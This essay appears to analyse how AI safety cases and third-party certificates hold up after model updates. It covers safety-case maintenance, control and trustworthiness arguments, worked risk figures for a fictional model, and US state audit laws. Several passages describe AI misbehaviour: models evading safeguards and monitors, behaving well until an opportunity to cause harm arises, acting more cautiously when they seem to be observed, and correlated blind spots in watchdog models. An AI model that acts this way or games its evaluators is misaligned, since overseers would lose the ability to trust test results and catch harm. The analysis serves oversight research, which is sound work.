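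M's evaluation still has uses. The developer should assume the successor can do whatever M did in the evaluation, and can rerun the test questions to find old weaknesses that have returned. OpenAI, for example, checks new models against jailbreaks from previous rounds of testing. If the developer keeps M available, evaluators can also run both models on new tests to measure how much the successor has advanced.

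A forecast can help the developer decide how much to test. If M scored far below the level of concern even with a large budget, and pessimistic assumptions about progress still leave a wide margin, a short test of the successor may be enough to confirm that the developer can postpone a full evaluation. The 2026 hacking results leave no such margin for frontier models. A reduced evaluation is easier to justify for a smaller successor that performs worse than M on demanding tests, but its developer would still need to test how it behaves.

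## Which parts of a safety argument can be reused after a change?

A developer may not have to repeat every test after a change. A safety case helps it decide which ones to repeat because, unlike a list of old test results, it records what each result was supposed to prove. Reviewers can trace the change through the safety case and find the conclusions that are no longer supported.

### Claims, arguments, evidence and assumptions

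*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 112 studies and divides a safety case into claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement that is true or false, such as "M refuses requests for help with biological weapons". Evidence is a record that reviewers can check, such as the results of a refusal test. An argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, for example because the test requests resemble those that attackers send.

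Arguments also depend on assumptions, for example, that the developer still uses the system prompt from the test. If the developer changes the prompt, the old results remain an accurate record of the test, but they may no longer support the claim.

Engineers often draw these links as a diagram. The University of York developed one widely used format in the 1990s and first tried it with companies such as Rolls-Royce, according to *The Goal Structuring Notation*, from REF, Britain's national assessment of university research. In *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, Kelly and McDermid used the format to trace the effects of a change. A reviewer can start at the changed item, follow the links to every claim that depends on it, and decide whether each claim still has enough support. A safety case may need revision even if nobody has changed the product, because new regulations and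 new evidence can also challenge it.

Tracing can flag too much or too little. The literature review *Safety Case Maintenance* found that companies still did this work by hand, which was expensive and prone to error. The automated methods it examined flagged more items than a change had affected. *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change* (Jaradat, Graydon and Bate, 2014) warns of the opposite problem, because the effect of a change may not be obvious and an assumption that holds in one setting may fail in another. Flagging too much wastes testing time, but a missed link can leave a false claim in the safety case.

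### From modular certification to dynamic safety cases

Safety engineers can limit the work of updating a safety case after a change by dividing it into modules that match the parts of the product. For each module, they record what the part guarantees and what they assume the other parts will provide. When they replace a part, they supply new evidence for its module and keep the rest, as long as the guarantees and assumptions still match. Composite evaluation of smart cards works similarly.

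*Using Sensitivity Analysis to Facilitate The Maintenance of Safety Cases* describes how to find the parts that need the closest attention. Engineers start with a fault tree, a diagram of how separate failures combine to cause an accident. They look for the events where the smallest change would push the system past its reliability target, then write a "contract" that links each event to the matching part of the safety case.

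Suppose M fails to refuse 0.1% of dangerous requests, and a separate filter misses 5% of the resulting answers. A dangerous answer then reaches the user on 0.005% of dangerous requests. If the limit is 0.01%, either rate alone could double without putting the combined rate over the limit. But if an update raises both rates by half, to 0.15% and 7.5%, the combined rate is about 0.011%, which is over the limit. The developer therefore needs a limit for the whole system as well as for each part.

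*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) left the question of when and how to update a safety case after deployment for further research. Cârlan and colleagues proposed dynamic safety cases as an answer the same year. Lee and colleagues describe these as linking claims to live measurements, called safety performance indicators, and using software to help people revise the case as the system changes. One indicator for M could be the share of dangerous test requests that it answers. If the share exceeded a set limit, the software would flag the refusal claim for review. This would reveal measured problems sooner, but reviewers would still have to look for problems that the developer had not chosen to measure.

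Lee and colleagues build on this idea in their "continuous-evolution pattern", an outline for arguing that a system is still acceptably safe after an update. The developer shows that it followed an approved procedure for making and reversing changes, compares the new and old versions on safety benchmarks, and confirms that the indicators are within limits set in advance. Each piece of evidence has a date and a link to earlier versions.

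The comparison is the weak point because it requires only that the new version show no statistically significant deterioration, and a worse version can easily pass if the test is small. If an update lowered M's refusal rate from 95% to 90%, a standard test with a separate sample of 100 requests for each version would miss the fall about 73% of the time. An equivalence test, like the one for a new chip, would require the developer to show that any fall was small.

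### Four kinds of argument and what breaks them

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts safety arguments into four kinds and compares them to reasons a robber won't steal a diamond: the robber is an infant, the robber is in jail, the robber is honest, or the head of a security company vouches that the diamond is safe. The paper rates how practical and strong these arguments are and how well they would work for very powerful AI. It doesn't rate how well they hold up after updates, but each argument's assumptions suggest which changes would break it.

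| Argument | Main assumptions | Changes that break it | Changes it may survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inability: the model cannot cause the harm, even without restrictions | Testers brought out its full ability, and it will not gain more | A more capable successor, training on relevant material, better agent software or much more computing | A new system prompt or filter |
| Control: safeguards prevent the harm | The model and its users cannot get past the safeguards, and nobody can steal the weights | A weaker filter, new permissions, stolen weights or a model that is better at evasion | Small changes to the model, if attacks on the safeguards still fail |
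| Trustworthiness: the model could cause the harm but will not | Its good behaviour in tests will continue in service | Retraining, a new system prompt, or uses and attacks unlike those in the tests | A new external filter, if testers examined the model without one |
| Deference: a trusted AI adviser judges the system safe | The adviser is competent and honest | A change to the adviser, or a new version that it has not assessed or cannot understand | Changes that the adviser has already examined |

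**Inability** arguments still hold when safeguards change, because testers assume there are none. Clymer and colleagues recommend testing easier versions of the dangerous task to measure the margin of safety. If M can complete only the easiest version, a modest improvement in agent software probably won't make it dangerous. But they rate inability arguments as weak for very capable systems, since a model that could automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some dangerous abilities too. The 2026 hacking results show that an inability argument can hold for one model and fail for the next.

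**Control** arguments depend on both the safeguards and the model, so a new model can break one even if the safeguards stay the same. Suppose a model keeps trying to cause harm, and its developer will shut it down the first time it is caught. If the attempts are independent, the chance that one succeeds before the developer catches any is

s / (s + c)

where *s* is the chance that an attempt succeeds and *c* is the chance that the developer catches it. If M succeeds in 1% of attempts and the developer catches 20%, the result is 4.8%. If a successor succeeds in 2% and the developer catches only 10%, it is 16.7%. Clymer and colleagues note that real attempts are not independent, because a model could learn from failures that nobody noticed. They suggest giving it some practice attempts before measuring these rates.

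Trustworthiness arguments are harder to preserve, because even training on a narrow task can change behaviour elsewhere. Clymer and colleagues recommend releasing a system in stages and watching for a rise in misbehaviour. This can reveal scattered failures, but might not reveal a model that behaves well until it has a good opportunity to cause harm. Giving such a model a new tool could create that opportunity.

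**Deference** to an AI adviser would make updates easier in one respect, because the adviser could assess each new version quickly. But updating the adviser would cast doubt on every safety case that relied on it. Clymer and colleagues wrote in March 2024 that AI systems were far from credible enough for this role. For successors that an adviser could not understand, they describe proceeding in small steps, with each trusted system helping to develop a slightly stronger one. A mistake at one step could affect all later ones.

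### What a new build leaves intact

Reynolds uses the philosopher Nelson Goodman's term "projectibility" for whether a finding about tested cases justifies a particular claim about untested ones. Every emerald examined so far is green, which fits the rule that all emeralds are green. It also fits the rule that emeralds are green if examined before a certain future date and blue otherwise. The observations alone cannot show which rule to extend to other emeralds. Similarly, M's test results fit both "models sold as M refuse dangerous requests" and "this build of M refuses dangerous requests". The two claims differ only when the developer releases another build.

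Reynolds would label each extension of a result as supported, defeated or unresolved. In a constructed example, lawyers at a firm review memos drafted by an AI system, and the firm accepts serious defects in no more than 3% of the finished memos. For one kind of request, 1 of 200 memos is defective. The firm can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 2.35%, so the claim that these memos meet the limit is supported. For another kind, 18 of 200 are defective, so the claim is defeated. For a later build of the model, the claim is unresolved because nobody has tested that build. A certificate should likewise treat an untested version as neither a pass nor a failure.

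Reynolds says that after an update, evaluators can often reuse the task definitions, the rules for choosing cases, the reference answers, the scoring method and evidence about unchanged parts of the workflow. Claims about the model's outputs need new evidence if the build has changed materially. If a provider will not freeze a version or explain what has changed, Reynolds recommends a narrower or conditional approval.

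A government pilot described by Lee and colleagues illustrates which parts of a safety argument could be reused after a model change. The pilot replaced one of two human reviewers of supplier bids with GPT-4o. On 200 synthetic bids, the AI and its human partner were inconsistent 2.8% of the time, compared with 3.0% for two humans and a limit of 5%. If OpenAI replaced the model, the agency could reuse the bids, the scoring rules, the limit and the result for two humans. It would have to measure the inconsistency rate between the AI and the human again. It might also need new scores from the human partner, because the AI shares its assessment with that person, which could influence their scores.

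### A small safety case for M

Suppose the developer of M wants to show that, over the next six months, M is unlikely to give a novice meaningful help in making a biological weapon. The case below has six supporting claims. A claim is "kept" if the old evidence still supports it, "rechecked" if the developer needs a targeted test or review to confirm that it does, and "lost" if it needs a new evaluation.

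| Claim | Evidence | (a) New system prompt | (e) Successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The test tasks cover the main ways M could help | Review by biologists | Kept | Rechecked: the tasks may be too easy or omit new kinds of help |
| 2. M cannot give meaningful help, even without safeguards | Capability tests with extra training and a large computing budget | Kept: the tests used their own prompts | Lost |
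| 3. M fails to refuse at most 0.1% of dangerous requests | Refusal tests with the old system prompt | Rechecked | Lost |
| 4. The filter misses at most 5% of M's dangerous answers | Filter tests on answers from M | Rechecked: M may word its answers differently | Lost: the successor's answers may be harder to recognise |
| 5. Outsiders cannot steal the weights | Security audit | Kept | Rechecked: the servers are the same, but a better model may attract more capable thieves |
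| 6. The developer suspends an account after ten dangerous requests | Logs and drills | Kept | Kept |

The conclusion follows if

claim 1 holds, and either claim 2 holds or claims 3, 4, 5 and 6 all hold

After the prompt change, claims 1 and 2 still support the conclusion. If M failed the capability tests by a wide margin, the developer could reasonably use the new prompt while it rechecks claims 3 and 4. If the case relied only on safeguards, the developer would have to finish those checks before using the new prompt.

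Neither argument for the conclusion can be reused unchanged for the successor. The developer must recheck claim 1 and then either show that the successor also cannot give meaningful help or obtain new evidence for the safeguards. If the successor can give meaningful help, only the safeguards argument remains.

Claim 6 stays true for the successor, but the limit of ten requests may no longer be strict enough. If attempts are independent, someone who makes ten requests has about a 0.05% chance of receiving a dangerous answer at M's rates. If the successor answers 1% of such requests and the filter misses 10% of those answers, the chance is about 1%, which is 20 times as high. Reviewers therefore need to recheck the argument that connects the claims, even where an individual claim is still true.

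### Interactions that the diagram misses

A safety case can show what a change affects only if the people who write it know the dependencies, and with learned systems they often don't. Lee and colleagues point out that safety-relevant behaviour may not be traceable to any design document. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of models that predict the consequences of actions, notes that errors can spread from one part of a system to another and persist through updates. Parts that share data or learned representations can also fail together.

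Clymer and colleagues describe a system in which harm occurs only if an AI agent and the two "watchdog" models monitoring it all fail. If each fails in 1% of cases and the failures are independent, all three fail together in one case in a million. If an update then builds all three on the same new model, giving them the same blind spots, they could fail together in as many as 1% of cases. A diagram showing three separate safeguards would not reveal this change.

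Evidence about how well people catch a model's errors can become outdated in the same way, even if the reviewers and their instructions stay the same. Reynolds suggests that a weaker legal model might invent citations, which reviewers easily catch, while a stronger one might leave out an important case, which they are less likely to notice. Suppose 10% of the old model's drafts are defective and reviewers miss 10% of the defects, so 1% of finished memos are defective. If only 5% of the new model's drafts are defective but reviewers miss 40% of the defects, 2% of finished memos are defective.

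End-to-end regression tests can catch some of these problems. The developer runs the same requests through the complete old and new systems, including filters, tools and human reviewers, and compares what reaches the user. In the legal example, the comparison would reveal the rise from 1% to 2% even if nobody had realised that the reviewers' success depended on the model.

Tests that repeat old tasks may not reveal a new way of causing harm. Like the tests for a new chip, they can also miss rare failures unless the sample is very large.

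It is therefore safer to assume that any change to the weights affects every claim about the model's outputs until tests show otherwise. Dependency tracing can still save a lot of work when only another layer changes, or when the evidence concerns task definitions or server security. Clymer and colleagues also want independent experts to prepare a "risk case", which argues that the system is unsafe, for regulators to consider alongside the developer's safety case. After an update, these experts could look for dependencies the developer missed.

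## Who would issue these certificates, and could they keep pace with releases?

A developer that reviews its own safety case after an update has an interest in finding that little has changed, so a certificate needs an issuer outside the company. American states have begun to decide who may do this work. Their new laws regulate auditors and developers' procedures, but don't limit how long a finding about a model stays valid.

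### Four things to certify

An issuer could certify a snapshot of a model, a deployed system, a chip or the way a developer works. This choice determines which updates invalidate the certificate.

| Object | What ends the certificate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | Any change to the weights | It leaves out the filters, prompts and tools around the model |
| Deployed system | A change to any layer, including the system prompt | It could lapse several times a month |
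| Chip | New hardware or unapproved firmware | It gives no evidence of how a model behaves |
| Developer's processes | A serious failure or change in the processes | It gives little evidence about any one model |

A certificate for the deployed system is the most useful to customers, because that is what they use, but one for the developer's processes is the easiest to keep valid. For example, ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, requires an organisation to set policies, assign responsibilities, assess risks and correct its procedures when they fail. Releasing a new model doesn't end the certificate. Certification bodies normally issue such management-system certificates for three years and check the organisation at least once a year.

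One audit of a developer's processes can cover every update made under them, which matters when there are only a few dozen evaluation organisations. It can also reveal a careless procedure before it allows a dangerous model to be released. Under UN Regulation 156, regulators certify carmakers' update processes for similar reasons, but the cars still need their own approval.

The weakness is that good procedures can still produce a bad release. If an auditor samples 20 past updates and finds that the developer handled all of them properly, the auditor can be 95% confident only that the developer mishandles fewer than about 14% of updates. At 21 updates a year, about three could still be mishandled, and the certificate doesn't identify which ones.

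Brundage and colleagues propose grading audits by how much confidence they deserve. Their four AI Assurance Levels run from audits of limited duration to continuous verification that should hold up even if a company tries to deceive the auditor. Customers could use the level to distinguish a brief inspection from a thorough one, but they would still need to know which version the auditor examined.

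### California's verifiers and registered auditors

California enacted two laws on auditors on 9 September 2026. SB 813 creates "independent verification organizations", auditors that the state designates as experts in assessing AI risks. The law (full text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for designation. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation, for example because of a conflict of interest, a misleading application or poor cybersecurity.

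SB 813 doesn't require any developer to hire a verifier. If someone sues a developer over harm caused by its model, an audit that followed a recognised standard counts as relevant evidence but does not settle the case. The law asks the agency to accept, where practicable, reports written for similar requirements, which would save developers from repeating an audit for another regulator. However, it has no rule on updated models and no expiry date for an audit.

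The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) analyses the bill's first draft, which would have had private bodies certify AI models. Each body would have had to specify how long its certificates lasted, "including technical thresholds for updates requiring renewed certification", and decertify models that no longer met its requirements. A body's own designation would have expired after three years, and the attorney general could have revoked it sooner if new technology made the body's methods obsolete.

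The same draft would have given developers a defence against many injury and property claims if their model was certified at the time of the harm. The committee's analysis warned that immunity reduces the incentive to take care. It also noted that the bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become a certifier and that the attorney general could not modify the certifiers' plans. A developer might have chosen whichever certifier had the loosest threshold for updates.

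Lawmakers later removed model certification from the bill, as the successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show. This also removed the renewal thresholds, although a certificate can include them without giving anyone immunity.

The second law, AB 1405, creates a public registry of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may offer or conduct audits of the controls a developer needs to comply with state law, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A voluntary test of whether a model can hack into a network would probably not count as such an audit.

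Each audit report must describe its scope, results and limitations, and the auditor must sign and date a statement that the audit followed the law. An auditor could name the exact snapshot in the scope section, but the law doesn't require this. It also doesn't set an expiry date for the report or require a new audit after an update. The state can remove an auditor that breaks the rules, after giving it notice and a chance to correct the problem or contest the removal. The law doesn't specify whether customers can still rely on that auditor's earlier reports.

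California could fill some of these gaps with regulations. Governor Gavin Newsom also asked a group of experts to recommend in November 2026 whether evaluators should work inside the leading developers and whether the state should define an adequate audit, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, concludes that California needs to strengthen its ability to evaluate AI. It also warns that acting too early can entrench ineffective policies, while waiting can leave society exposed. An expiry period fixed in statute would be harder to change as models improve, so these risks are a good reason to let an agency set and revise expiry periods, but a weaker reason to have none.

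### Illinois's yearly audits and the White House accord

Illinois has gone further by requiring frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls this requirement the first of its kind and puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation of the law and $3 million for later ones.

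The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in a version from before final passage, has an auditor mainly check whether the developer followed the law and its own published safety framework. It does not require the auditor to test a model. The framework must explain how the developer decides that a model has changed enough to need a new transparency report. An auditor could therefore find that a developer had ignored its own criteria for updates, but the act does not let the auditor replace criteria that are too loose.

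The act requires yearly audits, but its audit provisions set no expiry date for a report and no procedure for withdrawing one. Developers must also send the state, normally every three months, a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

Other governments are at an earlier stage. Virginia has told a legislative commission to recommend how to license AI auditors, which could lead to a bill in early 2027, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

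The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is voluntary. Its signatories promised to monitor risks, establish internal controls and bring in outside auditors or evaluators. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who may do this work, what makes them independent or how they should handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with very different audits. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance and would benefit from stricter qualifications, but her objection is sound. Her account mentions no rule for retesting updated models, no expiry date for assessments and no way to withdraw a favourable one.

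### How old would the latest audit be?

Five AI companies averaged about 21 updates each per year, according to a count by The Future Society, and about 13 of those could increase systemic risk. The count ends in January 2025 and includes new features as well as new models, so it is only a rough guide to current releases.

If auditors finish their tests every *A* months and take *L* months to publish the results, the age of the latest published evidence ranges from L to L + A months. Its average age is

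L + A/2

| Testing schedule | Time to publish | Average age of evidence | Updates since the tests, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 2 months | 8 months | 14 |
| Quarterly | 2 months | 3.5 months | 6 |
| Monthly, mostly automated | 1 week | About 3 weeks | 1 |

OpenAI went from its first "High" cybersecurity model to its first "Critical" one in seven months, so both releases could have fallen between two yearly audits. With quarterly testing, more than half of the average delay comes from publishing the results, so faster reporting would help as much as more frequent testing.

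Full outside evaluations of every risky update would require many more people. Thirteen updates a year at each of five companies would mean 65 evaluations. At 20 business days each, and about 230 working days in a year, these would occupy almost six teams full-time. Separate teams for biology, hacking, deceptive behaviour and safeguards would raise the total to about 23, not counting other developers or preparation time. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, quotes the Cambridge mathematician Maurice Chiodo, who says he has audited about 30 AI companies. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs expertise to match every role on the development team.

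Yearly audits are still reasonable for things that change slowly, such as who can stop a release or whether staff can report problems safely. They are much too slow to confirm that a model updated last week still refuses dangerous requests.

### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators could examine updates as engineers make them. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside frontier AI companies. At Anthropic, they would have access comparable to the company's own risk teams and could publish their findings. He wanted them to verify that companies were slowing AI development, but the same access would help them decide whether an old safety result still applied after an update. They could question an engineer who called a change minor right away, rather than read about the change months later.

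Working so closely with a company could also make evaluators less willing to criticise it. Chiodo expects them to become friends with the staff, and the law professor Lilian Edwards calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Regularly rotating evaluators between companies would reduce this problem, but each new evaluator would need time to learn how the company worked.

Anthropic would also keep the right to remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information from published findings. Amodei promises that the company would not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable, but Chiodo and Edwards doubt that this is enough. A certificate scheme could avoid part of the dispute by publishing only a version's identifier and whether its certificate is valid, suspended or withdrawn. If evaluators controlled that status, a company could keep technical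 details secret without hiding that its certificate was no longer valid.

Another difficulty for embedded evaluators is that models may behave differently with them than with customers. In August 2026, the nonprofit laboratory Transluce reported that frontier models change their behaviour depending on who the user seems to be. The effects were small on average, but models answered more cautiously when the user appeared to work for an AI company. An evaluator working inside Anthropic may therefore also need to test through an ordinary customer account.

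Chiodo recommends sampling a model's behaviour when it hasn't detected that it is being observed. Continuous monitoring of the live service could do this, and could also reveal faults that appear only under heavy load. But Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, points out that random samples of past conversations don't help evaluators anticipate new problems. A request for help with a pathogen might be too rare to appear in the sample. Monitoring can supplement pre-release tests, but it would be a poor replacement for them.

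### Short-lived certificates and automated retesting

Certificates that expire quickly limit how long a mistake can last. Websites already use such certificates to let browsers check their identity. Under rules that took effect in March 2026, these may last no more than 200 days, and the limit will fall to 47 days in 2029. Software can renew them because the main check is whether the applicant controls the web address.

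Renewing an AI certificate is harder because someone has to check the model's behaviour. If a certificate lasted 30 days and every renewal needed a 20-day evaluation, evaluators would spend most of their time on renewals. Automated tests could make short certificates practical. For each update to the fictional model M, software could compare refusals, test the filters and check the hashes of the deployed files. Experts would examine any results that exceeded a set limit and repeat the open-ended attacks less often.

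This approach already has a commercial precedent. Desai describes a joint offering from the AICPA (an American accountants' association) and AIUC that combines an examination of a company's controls with a certificate for AI agents. It includes technical retesting every quarter, which is four times as often as the Illinois audits but less often than many developers update their products.

Developers could optimise for these tests, as they could for the trigger tests that Abraham and Bucknall propose. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that evaluations that measure what assessors intend are still notoriously difficult to build. If a test is bad, running it every day produces misleading results more often. Experts should therefore be able to suspend a certificate if they discover a new attack, even if M still passes every automated test.

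### Who pays, and who calls a change minor?

Developers usually choose and pay their evaluators, who may not want to lose a client or access to a model. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator behind both auditor laws, says evaluators have told her they watch what they say so that companies will invite them back.

The defence of this system is that auditors depend on their reputations. The Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for AI audits, cites Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after approving the books of the fraudulent energy company Enron. But Andersen's reputation suffered only after the damage was done. Credit-rating agencies are a worse precedent. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told Jefferson Public Radio that bond sellers could effectively shop for the ratings they wanted before the 2008 financial crisis.

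Two new laws, SB 813 and the Illinois act, let developers pay auditors but prohibit payments that depend on the result. This stops a developer from offering a bonus for a pass, but the developer can still hire a different auditor the next year.

AB 1405 also prevents auditors from reviewing their own work, or from seeking a job with a company while they are auditing it. An earlier version would have banned them from taking a job there for 12 months afterwards. The enacted law has no such ban, so an evaluator could approve a model and apply for a job with its developer as soon as the audit ends.

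Siegel-Singh wants companies and governments to pay evaluators from a shared fund, an idea Anthropic has endorsed. The best evidence for this comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year field experiment in Gujarat, India. Under the usual system, factories chose and paid their auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories reduced their pollution.

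The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't prove that the fund alone would have worked. Measuring smoke is much easier than measuring whether an AI model is dangerous. But the experiment suggests that an AI scheme should combine shared funding with random assignment and rechecks. A central fund would need protection from a government that might cut its money over a finding it disliked.

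Rechecks would also discourage developers from labelling risky updates as minor. Suppose an auditor independently reviews a random 20% of the changes that a developer calls minor. If five of those labels are wrong, the chance of reviewing at least one of them is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

For a developer that makes 21 minor updates a year, this means about four reviews. The developer would have less to gain from a false label if finding one led the auditor to review all its recent changes. Updates that affect the most dangerous abilities should still go to an outside reviewer every time, because one mistake could do too much harm for sampling to be enough.

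### Urgent fixes

Developers can legitimately object that strict recertification can delay a repair. Suppose attackers get five dangerous answers a day through a hole in M's filter. If the developer must wait four weeks for an evaluation before closing the hole, the attackers get another 140. If there is a 2% chance that the repair opens an equally bad hole, which the evaluation would catch, waiting prevents only about three dangerous answers on average, so it is clearly better to install the repair at once.

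With a provisional certificate, a developer could install a repair after a short automated test and notify the issuer the same day. The certificate would stay valid for perhaps 30 days while evaluators checked the change, then lapse unless they approved it. The developer would not lose certification simply by patching a known flaw, as it can under the FIPS rules.

Developers might label ordinary updates as urgent to release them sooner, so the issuer could limit provisional certificates to changes that fix a documented vulnerability and refuse them for changes that add tools, permissions or abilities. If the only fix were a retrained model, the developer could tighten the old model's filters or suspend the affected feature while evaluators tested the new model.
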